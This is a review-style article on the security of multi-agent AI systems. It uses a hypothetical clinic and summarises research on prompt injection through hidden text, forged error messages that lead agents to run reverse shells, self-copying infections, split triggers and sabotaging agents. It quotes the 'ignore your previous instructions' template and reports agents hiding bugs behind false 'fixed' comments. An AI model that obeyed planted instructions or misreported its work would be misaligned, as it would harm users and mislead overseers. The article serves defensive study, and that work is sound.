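# Assessing the Security and Privacy of Multi-Agent AI Systems under Attack

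## Agents, attackers and what an assessment can claim

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that work on a task together and whose outputs affect one another. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that the agents coordinate and act with limited human supervision. Developers already use such systems for software engineering and scientific research and are bringing them into finance and medical triage, according to *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025). An attacker can reach such a system through the documents it reads, one of its own agents, or the channels and data stores that the agents share. Researchers can assess how well the system resists attack by attacking it and counting how often the attack works, or they can try to prove that a certain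 kind of harm cannot happen.

### The parts of a multi-agent system

An agent is a large language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) that acts over several steps instead of answering once. A developer gives it a role, instructions and usually some tools. A tool is ordinary software that the agent can call, such as a database search or a mail program. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Agents often keep a private memory of what they have received and done. Many systems also have a shared memory, which more than one agent can read or write. For example, MetaGPT, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, has a common pool of messages. The orchestrator is the agent that divides a task and hands the parts to the others.

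It can be hard to tell whether a system has several agents. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, counts participants as separate agents if others can address them individually and their outputs can change what the others do. They can all run on the same underlying model. A pipeline in which one agent plans, criticises and checks its own work does not count as several agents, however many steps it has.

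Designers also decide which agents may send messages to which. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, work with three arrangements:

- In a star, all messages pass through a central orchestrator, and the other agents have no direct contact.
- In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order and each receives the output of the one before it.
- In a mesh, agents write to each other directly and no agent has control over the whole.

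He and colleagues describe any such arrangement by listing, for each agent, the set of agents it may receive from and the set it may send to. With four agents, a star and a chain each have three links and a full mesh has six. For security, the position of the links matters more than their number. In a star, an attacker's text can reach the other outer agents only through the central agent, which may block it or pass it to everyone. In a chain, each agent may summarise what it received, and the summary can omit a warning as easily as an attack. A mesh has many routes and no central agent to oversee them.

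### A referral letter at a clinic

A hypothetical outpatient clinic runs four agents in a star. The coordinator, or orchestrator, receives requests from staff. A records agent can read incoming documents and open patient files, a scheduling agent can read and change the calendar, and a mail agent can send email to any address. All four can read and write a shared case note for each patient. Referral letters come from outside the clinic, usually from family doctors. The clinic has no control over what a letter contains and little certainty about who sent it.

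A receptionist asks the system to book a first appointment for the patient in the new referral and to notify the patient and the family doctor. The coordinator splits the request into tasks and gives the first to the records agent. The records agent calls its document tool, and the full text of the referral letter enters its context, the text the model uses to predict what comes next. The letter contains the patient's name, a description of a suspected heart rhythm disorder and a request for an appointment within two weeks. The records agent matches the name to a file and writes "cardiology, within 14 days" into the case note. The coordinator then asks the scheduling agent for a slot. That agent reads the case note, calls the calendar, reserves Thursday at 10:20 and reports back. Finally, the coordinator has the mail agent send the date to the patient and an acknowledgement to the family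 doctor.

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) illustrates a normal pipeline with a travel service. A client agent splits a trip into subtasks and routes them to a flight agent and a hotel agent, which have their own databases.

At the clinic, the receptionist gave only the first instruction, and agents wrote all the later ones. The mail agent had no contact with the receptionist and acted because the coordinator told it to. The letter, which a stranger wrote, changed the calendar, as it should have. Preventing letters from influencing the agents at all would protect the clinic from malicious letters, but it would also stop the clinic from booking appointments.

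### Prompt injection

Now suppose the letter also contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, for whoever processes the referral to attach the patient's complete file to the acknowledgement and copy it to a second address. This is a prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in content an agent reads and the agent follows them as if they were legitimate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a similar case, a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions for a recruiter's system to approve it for interview. The applicant has no access to the system and only has to write the document.

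David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the weakness to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely, because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a properly built query never lets a form entry become a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's sentence as a single run of text, with no such division, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers can train a model to give priority to the instructions, or mark the stranger's text as data, and both make an attack harder. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and he would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

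A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges exploits for their own ends. Six national cyber security agencies give an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives a procurement agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

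In the clinic, the deputy's role is split among several agents. The records agent reads the letter but cannot send mail, and the mail agent, which can, never sees the letter. For the hidden line to work, the records agent has to include it in its report as something still to do, the coordinator has to accept it as part of the job, and the mail agent has to carry out the resulting order, which reaches it well-formed and from its usual source. Yang and colleagues trace the same route in published attacks, where outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. Each handover may look valid when examined alone. He and colleagues note that most existing frameworks let agents act on the messages they receive without any verification, so in such a framework no check would stop the mail agent from carrying out the order.

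### Where the attacker stands

The letter writer is only one possible attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's starting position, what the attacker can do and which property the defender wants to protect. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions.

The attacker controls *outside content*, meaning documents, web pages or services outside the system. In the clinic, this attacker is the author of the letter, who has no login and may see only the emails the system sends.

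An *authorized user* has legitimate access to the system and attacks it through the request itself. The six agencies describe an insider who tells a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write to those files, so it does both. At the clinic, a receptionist who may book appointments but not open files could ask the coordinator to look up a neighbour's test results "for scheduling purposes".

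In the *member agent* position, the attacker controls one or more of the agents. The clinic might rent its scheduling agent from a supplier and be unable to see the model or its instructions. Arif, Lou and Zheng study a supply-chain case of this kind, in which somebody has tampered with the hidden template of a remote agent. Their attack also needs a trigger in the user's prompt, which shows that one attack can use more than one position. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials gains much the same control, because they can pose as that agent.

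*Shared infrastructure.* The attacker controls a component that all the agents depend on: the coordinator, the memory store, the message router, or the monitoring and defence software. Yang and colleagues include the coordinator in this category, although it is itself an agent. An attacker with write access to the clinic's case notes could change "within 14 days" to "within 14 weeks" without planting an instruction, and every agent would then behave correctly on false information.

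How dangerous an attacker is depends on abilities, persistence and knowledge as well as position. Two attackers who each control one agent may differ in whether they can also alter shared memory or delegate tasks, and in how long they stay in the system. He and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge: a black-box attacker knows no more than an ordinary user, a gray-box attacker can work out part of the design, and a white-box attacker has access to everything. Most real outsiders are probably closer to gray-box than black-box, since anyone can guess that a clinic has an agent for appointments. A usable threat model for the clinic might describe an outsider who can send any number of letters, knows that agents handle records and mail but has not seen their instructions, and wants a patient's file sent to an outside address.

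### What there is to protect

Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers only these three in its planned security controls, and treats single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate cases. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order.) Once agents pass decisions and permissions to one another, integrity covers several different things, which it helps to consider separately.

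Integrity of actions means that the system does what an authorised task calls for and nothing else. Nobody can judge this from the action alone. The mail agent may be right to send a summary of a patient's history to an outside doctor treating that patient, but the same email is a breach if a hidden line in a letter caused it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) therefore define security by context in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They ask whether the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, whether each action serves that objective, whether the command came from an authenticated source, and whether information flows respect privilege boundaries.

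Proper use of delegated authority is a related property that arises between agents. When the receptionist asks for a booking, the coordinator receives permission to contact this patient and this doctor about this appointment, and passes part of that permission on. The permission should keep its origin, purpose and limits each time it is passed on. Yang and colleagues call the loss of these a transitive authorization failure, which can happen even when no message is false. Suppose the clinic once allowed the mail agent to send a complete file to a hospital during an emergency transfer, and nobody withdrew the permission. A letter that arrives a month later can lead the agent to use it again. The six agencies warn about such stale approvals, which arise when software checks a permission only at start-up.

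When agents in a system decide together, the group decision needs its own protection. Suppose the clinic's coordinator cannot determine how urgent a referral is, so it asks the other three agents to vote, each with different information (the patient's history, past cancellations, and earlier letters from the same practice). Two votes out of three decide the matter. An attacker who controls one agent might win by persuading another. The vote can also fail if all three agents base their answers on the summary that the records agent left in the case note, because the three votes then rest on a single piece of evidence. Yang and colleagues list this loss of independence as a separate risk from the corrupted decision itself, and point out that a shared model or a shared poisoned source can cause it without collusion among the agents.

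Availability means that the system keeps working for the people who depend on it. He and colleagues mention attacks that make agents send each other longer and longer messages until a planner times out. For example, a letter that makes the records agent and the coordinator endlessly ask each other for clarification would hold up every other patient's booking that morning. Yang and colleagues count a breach only when one party's attack degrades the service that others receive, so ordinary slowness does not qualify. They also treat the spread of an attack as a failure in its own right. A line planted in the letter can act again next week if the records agent has saved it to shared memory, even if somebody has since deleted the letter.

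Confidentiality here means both keeping data from outsiders and limiting each agent to the data it needs. The first requires that the patient's file not reach the second address. The second requires that the scheduling agent receive a name, a specialty and a deadline, but not the diagnosis or a psychiatric history that the family doctor mentioned in passing. If the records agent pastes the whole letter into the shared case note, the scheduling and mail agents hold all of it, which breaches the second requirement even though no outsider has learned anything.

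That is a breach in the second sense, and it matters even if nothing further goes wrong, for example if the scheduling agent runs on a supplier's computers. It also makes a breach of the first kind easier, because the one agent that can write to the outside world now holds information worth stealing. An inspector who reads only the emails that leave the clinic would miss the second kind of breach. Agents can also combine information that looks harmless. One that knows only a patient's address and another that knows only that somebody has an oncology appointment on Thursday can together reveal more than either was meant to know.

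### Two kinds of claim

Suppose the clinic's supplier announces that the system is secure against malicious letters. This claim could rest on an assessment, which tests the system against a stated set of attacks. Testers write 200 letters with planted instructions and run each one five times, because an agent may act differently on identical prompts. The file reaches the outside address in 12 of the 1,000 runs, so the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a defined goal, is 1.2%. If the 12 successes came from 10 different letters, and the testers count a letter as successful when it works at least once, the rate is 5%. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one is reported. Yang and colleagues, who audited 44 evaluations, found the same term used for different counts. The testers should also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the system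 completes, because agents could prevent every leak by refusing every letter.

An assessment states what fraction *r* of a finite set *T* of attacks succeeded when the testers ran them against one version *v* of the system. This statement remains true even if an attack outside *T* would succeed, so a rate of zero shows only that the attacks in *T* failed against *v*.

A formal guarantee is a proof that the property *P* holds for every attack *a* that satisfies the assumptions *M*. The proof can cover infinitely many attacks, including ones nobody has thought of, but it applies only when the assumptions hold. For the clinic, the assumptions might be that all outgoing mail passes through a small checking program, that this program correctly identifies which data came from a patient's file, and that the attacker cannot alter it. Under these assumptions, one could try to prove that no file is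 sent to an unapproved address, whatever the language models do.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) seeks a criterion of this type for agents that first make a plan and then execute it. The criterion has to cover every behaviour of a worst-case model within a stated threat model. It compares the agent with a reference agent that executes the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. In the clinic's case, sending an acknowledgement to the family doctor is not a violation, because the reference agent would send it too. Sending the copy to the second address would be a violation, because only the injection caused it.

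A new letter that succeeds also affects the two claims differently. It does not contradict the assessment, which covered only the letters in *T*. If it satisfies every assumption in *M*, it refutes the guarantee and means that the proof contains an error. If it succeeded because an assumption was false at the clinic, the theorem is still true but did not apply there.

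## Experiments with malicious content from outside the system

At the clinic, no single agent both reads strangers' letters and sends mail. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly gotten malicious text past this kind of safeguard, usually because non-malicious agents passed it on during their ordinary work.

### How honest agents relay an instruction

Suppose that the letter writer gives no order at all. The hidden text instead imitates an automatic notice from the family doctor's practice, according to which the practice rejects any acknowledgement that arrives without the patient's complete file and a copy to a second address. The text could then travel as follows:

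1. The coordinator asks the records agent what the booking requires. The records agent reports the specialty, the deadline and the practice's supposed rule about acknowledgements.
2. The coordinator still has to notify the family doctor and now has an obstacle to deal with. It adds a step to its plan and asks the records agent for the file.
3. The records agent, which is allowed to open patient files, supplies it.
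4. The coordinator orders the mail agent to send the acknowledgement with the file to both addresses, and the mail agent does so.

Each handover seems reasonable on its own. The records agent reported what the letter contained, the coordinator worked around a problem, and the mail agent obeyed its coordinator. The damage happened in the first step, when "the letter claims that the practice requires this" became "the practice requires this". After that, no later agent could tell that the rule came from a stranger. Yang and colleagues point out that an ordinary summary can lose a message's origin in this way.

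### Web pages that lead a system to run malicious code

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this kind of attack on working software. They distinguish the data that agents pass on from the metadata, the status reports and error messages that an orchestrator uses to decide which agent acts next. Their attack forges metadata. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file or web page, and the text there imitates an error message: access is denied, and the file opens only if it is run as a program. The reading agent returns this text as its result, the orchestrator looks for a way around the error, and the code-executing agent runs the file. In most tests the file contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it.

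The team tested AutoGen (with three different orchestrators), Crew AI and MetaGPT, all open-source frameworks, close to their default settings. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although only the OpenAI models worked in Crew AI. The team tested each pairing of orchestrator and model with two wordings of the user's request and three forged errors, repeating each combination ten times, for 60 runs per pairing. They had modified the code-executing agent to log the attempt and stop instead of running the malicious program.

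In the main test, a web page directed the system to download a second, malicious file. Triedman and colleagues report average attack success rates of 45% to 64% for the five orchestrators. Four of these averages are lower than the plain mean of the per-model rates printed beside them, so the per-model rates are the better guide. The table compares the per-model rates with the results when the user directly asked for the malicious program.

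| Model | Success when the user asks directly (average over orchestrators) | Success through a malicious web page (range over orchestrators) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 2–60% |

GPT-4o never complied with the direct request and refused it outright in 72% of runs, but systems built on it ran the attacker's code in most runs. No one in the hijacked system made the kind of recognisable harmful request that GPT-4o's safety training had taught it to refuse.

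The team also tried three older injection templates of the "ignore your previous instructions" kind, which succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs. They conclude that their attack differs in kind from indirect prompt injection, but that depends on the definition. If prompt injection covers any planted instruction that an agent follows as legitimate, the forged error message also counts, and the comparison shows how much the wording matters. Testing with only the older templates would have made these systems look almost perfectly secure, even though a different web page could take them over.

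The success rate also varied with how the attack was delivered. When a single page held both the forged error and the program, the attack succeeded against AutoGen in only 19% to 22% of runs. A screenshot of the text, with nothing for software to parse, worked in 27% to 36%. The researchers also attempted data theft in Crew AI, using planted instructions for the agents to compile a profile of the user and send it out. This worked in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the text came from a file or the web.

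The logs show that in one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell, with a comment warning against running it, and the executing agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which shows that warnings can get lost between agents.

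All four models date from 2024, and the team left existing injection defences to later work. ControlValve, a later defence, addresses this weakness by restricting which agents each agent may call.

### When the request comes from another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) examined a single handover. They delivered the same malware to 18 models by three routes and counted an attack as successful if the malware ran on the victim's machine.

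- *Direct injection.* The prompt itself contained the command, and the agent had access to a terminal, where it could run programs. 17 of the 18 models ran the malware (94.4%).
- *Poisoned retrieval source.* The agent looked up documents before answering an innocent question, and the researchers had hidden the command in one of them, in tiny white type on white. 15 models ran it (83.3%).
- *Peer agent.* The agent that read the poisoned document had no terminal and passed the command to a second agent that had one. All 18 models ran it (100%).

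Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 did not run the command in the poisoned document but ran it when another agent requested it. In all successful attacks through documents and other agents, the user still received a correct answer to the original question and had no reason to suspect anything.

Each percentage is the share of models that failed at least once. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six malicious prompts, with up to three runs each, and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. This way of counting does not fully explain the difference between the routes, because a single prompt worked on all 18 models through a peer agent, while the best prompt for the poisoned document worked on 14.

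None of the 18 models resisted all three routes. They included products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, in versions dated November 2024 to July 2025. This result is enough to refute the idea that a developer could pick a good model and leave the rest to its training, but not to estimate what share of all models would fail. Even in a random sample, 18 failures out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of about 85%, and this sample was not random, since many of the models belong to the same few families.

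The researchers think that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but this explanation is also less certain than the result. The second agent may have obeyed because its only job was to carry out what the first one sent, or because the command reached it without the suspiciously pushy wording that had surrounded it in the document. A test in which a human sent the same bare command to an agent with the same job would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

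A smaller test with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. Direct injection and the poisoned document still worked, because the models passed on a command attached to the address. The attack through a peer failed on all three models, because the second agent extracted only the address. When a file-search program that can also launch other programs replaced this tool, the peer attack worked on all three again. For the clinic, this suggests examining the mail tool closely. If it could write only to addresses already on file for the patient and the family doctor, no agent could send mail to the second address in the letter, even if every agent accepted that address as genuine.

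### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction can stop spreading if one agent leaves it out of a summary. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) addresses this with planted text that instructs each agent to reproduce it in full for the next. The text also tells agents to abandon their task, assigns them jobs according to their tools, and includes a space where stolen data accumulates. In the data-theft scenario, a document-reading agent picks up the text, a database agent adds customer records to it, and a coding agent writes the program that sends everything out. For scams, the last agent does not reproduce the text, so the user sees a malicious link but not the instructions.

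As a control, Lee and Tiwari used a version that did not copy itself and only told the first agent to pass on an order. They tested both versions on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 120 user instructions involving emails, PDFs and web pages. When every agent could see the whole message history, copying raised the success of scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% for GPT-4o and 209% for GPT-3.5. For data theft with more than three agents, the non-copying version did about 8% better, probably because having to reproduce the text gave agents another chance to make a mistake.

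Letting agents see only part of the history is a sensible precaution, and it did reduce infections. The self-copying attack's success fell by about 20%, but it could still reach a third agent reliably, while the version that didn't copy itself seldom got past two.

The attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. When it failed on GPT-4o, it was usually because the model ignored the planted text (66% of failed attacks, against 9% for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 more often garbled the text when copying it or did nothing useful, and these errors account for the attack's lower success rate on it.

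A further experiment put 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents into a simulated town where they talked in random pairs. The researchers overwrote one agent's instructions at the start, so the experiment measured how an infection spreads between agents, not how it enters the system. The infection took 4.7 turns on average to reach every agent in a group of 10, and about 11 turns in a group of 50. It soon disappeared unless the malicious text also manipulated the scores that decide which memories an agent recalls.

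Lee and Tiwari mention an earlier "AI worm" that spread between the email assistants of different users. In *Breaking Agents* (2024), an agent that was fairly robust against an attack could still pass it on to more susceptible ones. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a later attack that uses copying between agents to expose a system's design. It enters through a user's query and has every agent add details of its own setup before passing the text along, so that the final answer reveals them. Lee and Tiwari proposed defending against copying attacks by marking agents' replies as coming from an agent. This was insufficient alone, but they report good protection when it was combined with existing safeguards.

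### Fragments that are harmless until combined

A filter that checks messages one at a time is much less likely to catch a fragment of a malicious instruction than a complete one. *Divide and Inject* (2026) describes how to split an instruction within outside content. Two fragments each contain part of the action, target, tool or data, and a separate cue tells the agent to find and combine them. The method discards any candidate in which one piece reveals the whole instruction. The attack targets a single agent reading one long text, but at the clinic the fragments could arrive in two letters weeks apart and end up together in the shared case note.

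*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tests the split between a trigger in the user's request and a remote agent's tampered template, so its attacker controls more than outside content. A client agent cuts the request into segments, and a router sends each segment *s* to an agent. The probability that it reaches the compromised agent *a\** is

Pr(*a\** | *s*) = min(1, α·A(*s*) + ρ·A(*s*)·K(*s*)),

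where A(*s*) is 1 if the segment concerns a user account and 0 otherwise, and K(*s*) is 1 if it contains the trigger. The number α is the router's ordinary tendency to send account matters to that agent, and ρ is the additional pull of the trigger.

The experiment has four conditions: no attack, the trigger alone, the template alone, and both. The two conditions with a single half are essential because if the template alone caused the harmful behaviour, this would be an ordinary tampered agent, which an inspector could find by testing it. With GPT-5-mini and ρ at 0.8, the attack succeeded in 73% of runs with both halves, 5% with the trigger alone, 3% with the template alone, and 0% with neither. With Llama 4 Scout, it succeeded in 69% of runs with both.

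Arif, Lou and Zheng counted an attack as successful when the compromised agent printed a reserved marker word, which shows that the two halves of the attack came together but not that they caused damage. They also assumed a value for ρ, which represents how far a phrase can sway a router, rather than measuring it on a real router. At ρ = 0, the attack succeeded 22% of the time with GPT-5-mini. Still, the results expose a weakness in filters that check one message at a time. Several models built to flag malicious text caught a fair number of the unoptimised attacks, but far fewer once the researchers had optimised the placement of the halves. Restricting agents to approved tools and to their own segment of the request lowered the success rate, but not to zero.

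### Six systems under the same attacks

The experiments above used different attacks on different systems, so readers cannot rank the systems from their results. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for agent cascading injection, an attack that enters at one agent and compromises others that trust its output. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term.

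The benchmark has 1,356 cases, each of which pairs an ordinary task in mathematics, programming, science or medicine with one of 28 attacks. The attacks try to hijack the system for another purpose, disrupt its work or extract secrets. To create the attacks, the researchers repeatedly altered an initial attack, ran the variants on several systems and used a language model to select those that were inconspicuous and harmful. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, its role description or its messages in transit. Only attacks through the inputs correspond to outside content like the clinic's letter. The main results combine all three routes, so they don't show how often outside content alone succeeds.

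These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Programming tasks solved without attack | Hijacking success, programming | Hijacking success, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 14% | 20% | 0% |
| AgentVerse | 58% | 48% | 23% |
| AutoGen | 51% | 81% | 47% |
| Self Consistency | 53% | 95% | 15% |
| LLM Debate | 54% | 100% | 25% |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 100% | not tested |

CAMEL seems to be the most secure, but it solved only 7% of the medical tasks even without an attack. A system that fails to follow instructions will also fail to follow an attacker's. AgentVerse is a better example of resistance because it solved the most programming tasks and was hijacked less often than any system except CAMEL. An and colleagues attribute part of both systems' resistance to their critic roles. In a separate experiment, they kept the links between agents the same and changed only the role descriptions,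 and one attack went from almost always succeeding to mostly failing. Knowing which agents communicate with each other is therefore a poor basis for predicting a system's security.

The programming results are much worse than the medical ones for every system tested on both. Code is long, and planted lines are easy to hide in it. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B and found GPT-4o-mini the most resistant of the three. Cost kept them from testing newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

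Their tests of defences on programming tasks show why a single success rate can mislead. One defence repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. In MetaGPT this cut hijacking from 79% to 10% but raised the extraction of secrets from 60% to 72%, because the extraction attacks hide inside the task and repeating it reinforced them. AGrail, which uses an agent to run safety checks, lowered hijacking in MetaGPT to 12%, but the share of tasks solved when there was no attack fell from 58% to 7%. The team's own defence, ACI-Sentinel, removes everything from an agent's state that the task does not need. It stopped all hijacking in MetaGPT and reduced extraction in AutoGen from 54% to 0.2%, but disruption in AgentVerse rose from 60% to 74%. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would be a harder test than a fixed set of attacks.

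*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) also reports a large reduction. In tests of 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system, four architectural defences together lowered the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Whether 4.2% is acceptable depends on what the attacks that still succeed achieve and how often an attacker can try.

### Agents that meet through a protocol

The clinic's developers chose all four of its agents, but agents from different suppliers can also find each other and work together through an agent-to-agent protocol. This is a set of rules for discovering what another agent can do, giving it a task and receiving the result. The best known is Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which passed to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, according to *We Have All the Cards* (2026). Each agent has a capability card (called an agent card in A2A), a short file written by the agent's owner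 that gives its name, network address and skills. If a coordinator's language model reads these cards to choose an agent for a task, a false or manipulative card is another form of malicious outside content.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on such systems into two groups. Supply-chain attacks tamper with the components that a system takes in. If the clinic looked for a translation service, for example, an attacker could publish a card that claims medical certification and receive the letters to translate. Protocol-logic attacks exploit the rules of the exchange and can work even if every component is genuine. If the rules let an agent request further information about a task without proving that the request belongs to that task, a legitimate translation service could obtain the patient's file by asking a follow-up question. Checking cards more carefully would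 help against the false translator, but preventing the follow-up attack would require changing the rules or adding a check to them.

The benchmark contains six attacks that cover all stages of an A2A exchange and threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. Li and colleagues ran them on the A2A project's official demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance, and paired them with harmless tasks to measure usefulness as well. They report that the attacks were highly effective and consistently got past the default safeguards. Demonstration systems are meant to show how a protocol works, so these results are evidence about the defaults developers start from, not about hardened products. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) cites a benchmark in which researchers used a chain of several steps to divert a payment on a commercial platform.

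*Agent-Canary-Mas* also makes a stricter comparison by running tasks in matched pairs that share the same model, links, tools and transport settings, and differ only in what a participant controls, such as its card or messages. A tester who introduced a malicious card and switched models at the same time could not tell which change caused a failure.

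## Experiments with compromised agents inside the system

Suppose the attacker controls the clinic's rented scheduling agent instead of writing a letter. The other agents already act on what this agent tells them, so the attacker no longer has to get an instruction past a reader. The agent can report that cardiology has nothing free for six weeks when Thursday is open. It can ask the records agent for the diagnosis "to pick the right room", or argue for the wrong answer when the agents vote on how urgent a referral is. An attacker who controls two agents can have each confirm the other's false reports, possibly through messages that look ordinary to anyone monitoring them.

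The compromised scheduling agent cannot send mail or open files, so the damage it can do depends mostly on how much the honest agents rely on it and whether any of them can check what it reports.

### One faulty member in six systems

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse a system does its ordinary work when one agent keeps making mistakes, which they introduced in two ways.

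AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role description. The model identifies the agent's task, lists mistakes that the other agents would probably overlook, and writes a new description under which the agent still does its job but makes those mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and edits the messages it sends. This gives the researchers exact control over the number and type of errors, which they cannot get by instructing an agent to make mistakes. By default, AutoInject alters every message from the chosen agent and introduces errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in each.

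The team tried both methods on six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Two were linear (chains), two were flat (meshes), and two were hierarchical, with one agent above several others that also talked among themselves. The team made one agent faulty at a time and did not warn the others. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare.

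Averaged over both models and both methods, performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The order was the same for each model and each method. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the agent at the top of the hierarchy, which sees several versions of an answer from agents working on the same subtask and can discard a bad one. In a linear system, the next agent gets only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

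The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, without reconciling them with the 5.5%. Each arrangement is also represented by only two systems, and the systems differ in their prompts and number of agents as well as in how the agents are linked. One linear and one flat system did only the programming problems, where errors reduced performance most, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. This may widen the gap between the hierarchical systems and the others.

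More importantly, the faulty agent in the main experiment was always one that did the work, such as a coder or a debater, and never one that judged it. A separate programming test included faults in the agents that hand out work. CAMEL scored 29.3 out of 100 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty "user" agent, which directs the assistant. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Both systems did modestly worse when the faulty agent was the one directing the work. A hierarchy therefore protects the clinic against a bad scheduling agent but helps little against a bad coordinator.

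Programming performance fell by 22.6%, arithmetic by 9.9%, text comparison by 5.4% and translation by 4.7%. Programming tolerates errors less well than translation because one wrong line can break a program. Huang and colleagues add that the other agents often overlook errors in the subjective tasks because those tasks have no strict standard of correctness, so a small drop there doesn't mean that the agents caught the errors.

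GPT-4o was also more effective at sabotage. Under AutoTransform, performance fell by 11.4% in systems running on GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% in those running on GPT-4o. The GPT-3.5 agents gradually lost track of their instructions to make mistakes, especially when other agents asked for corrections, or failed to produce errors that were subtle enough, while the GPT-4o agents followed the instructions. Moving a system to a stronger model may therefore not make it safer, because the compromised agent runs on the stronger model too.

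Some systems did better with an error added. The largest gain was 12.1%, in a GPT-3.5 debate system that compared texts. In one CAMEL conversation, AutoInject placed an obvious mistake beneath a line of code that was already wrong. The other agent noticed the new mistake and sent the code back, and the rewrite corrected both. For the same reason, raising the share of lines containing errors in each message from 40% to 60% improved the results of three systems. A competent attacker would therefore use few errors and hide them well. In all six systems, an agent could hide a bug by adding a comment that claimed to have corrected it, and the other agents accepted the code.

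### What a reviewing agent recovers

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. The Challenger adds a line to every agent's role description that allows the agent to question messages from the others. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds. The table shows the share of programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, a linear system with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

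| Defence | No faulty agent | Faulty role description | Errors inserted into messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a recovery of up to 96.4% of the lost performance, is the best result in this table. Both defences together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost to a faulty role description. The Inspector alone recovered about 95% of the loss in that case and about 76% when the errors were in the messages. The defences barely reduced performance when all the agents were honest. By contrast, the safety-checking defence AGrail left MetaGPT unable to do most of its programming tasks in An and colleagues' tests.

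These results are good, but the mistakes were not designed to get past an inspector. The false-comment trick suggests what an adaptive attacker would try. Programming also suits a reviewer unusually well, because the message itself contains the evidence of the error. If the clinic's scheduling agent falsely reports that Thursday is full, an inspector would have to check the calendar to find the error, because nothing in the message looks wrong. An Inspector that can rewrite every message in the system is also an attractive target, since whoever controls it controls the shared infrastructure.

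### Altered messages between honest agents

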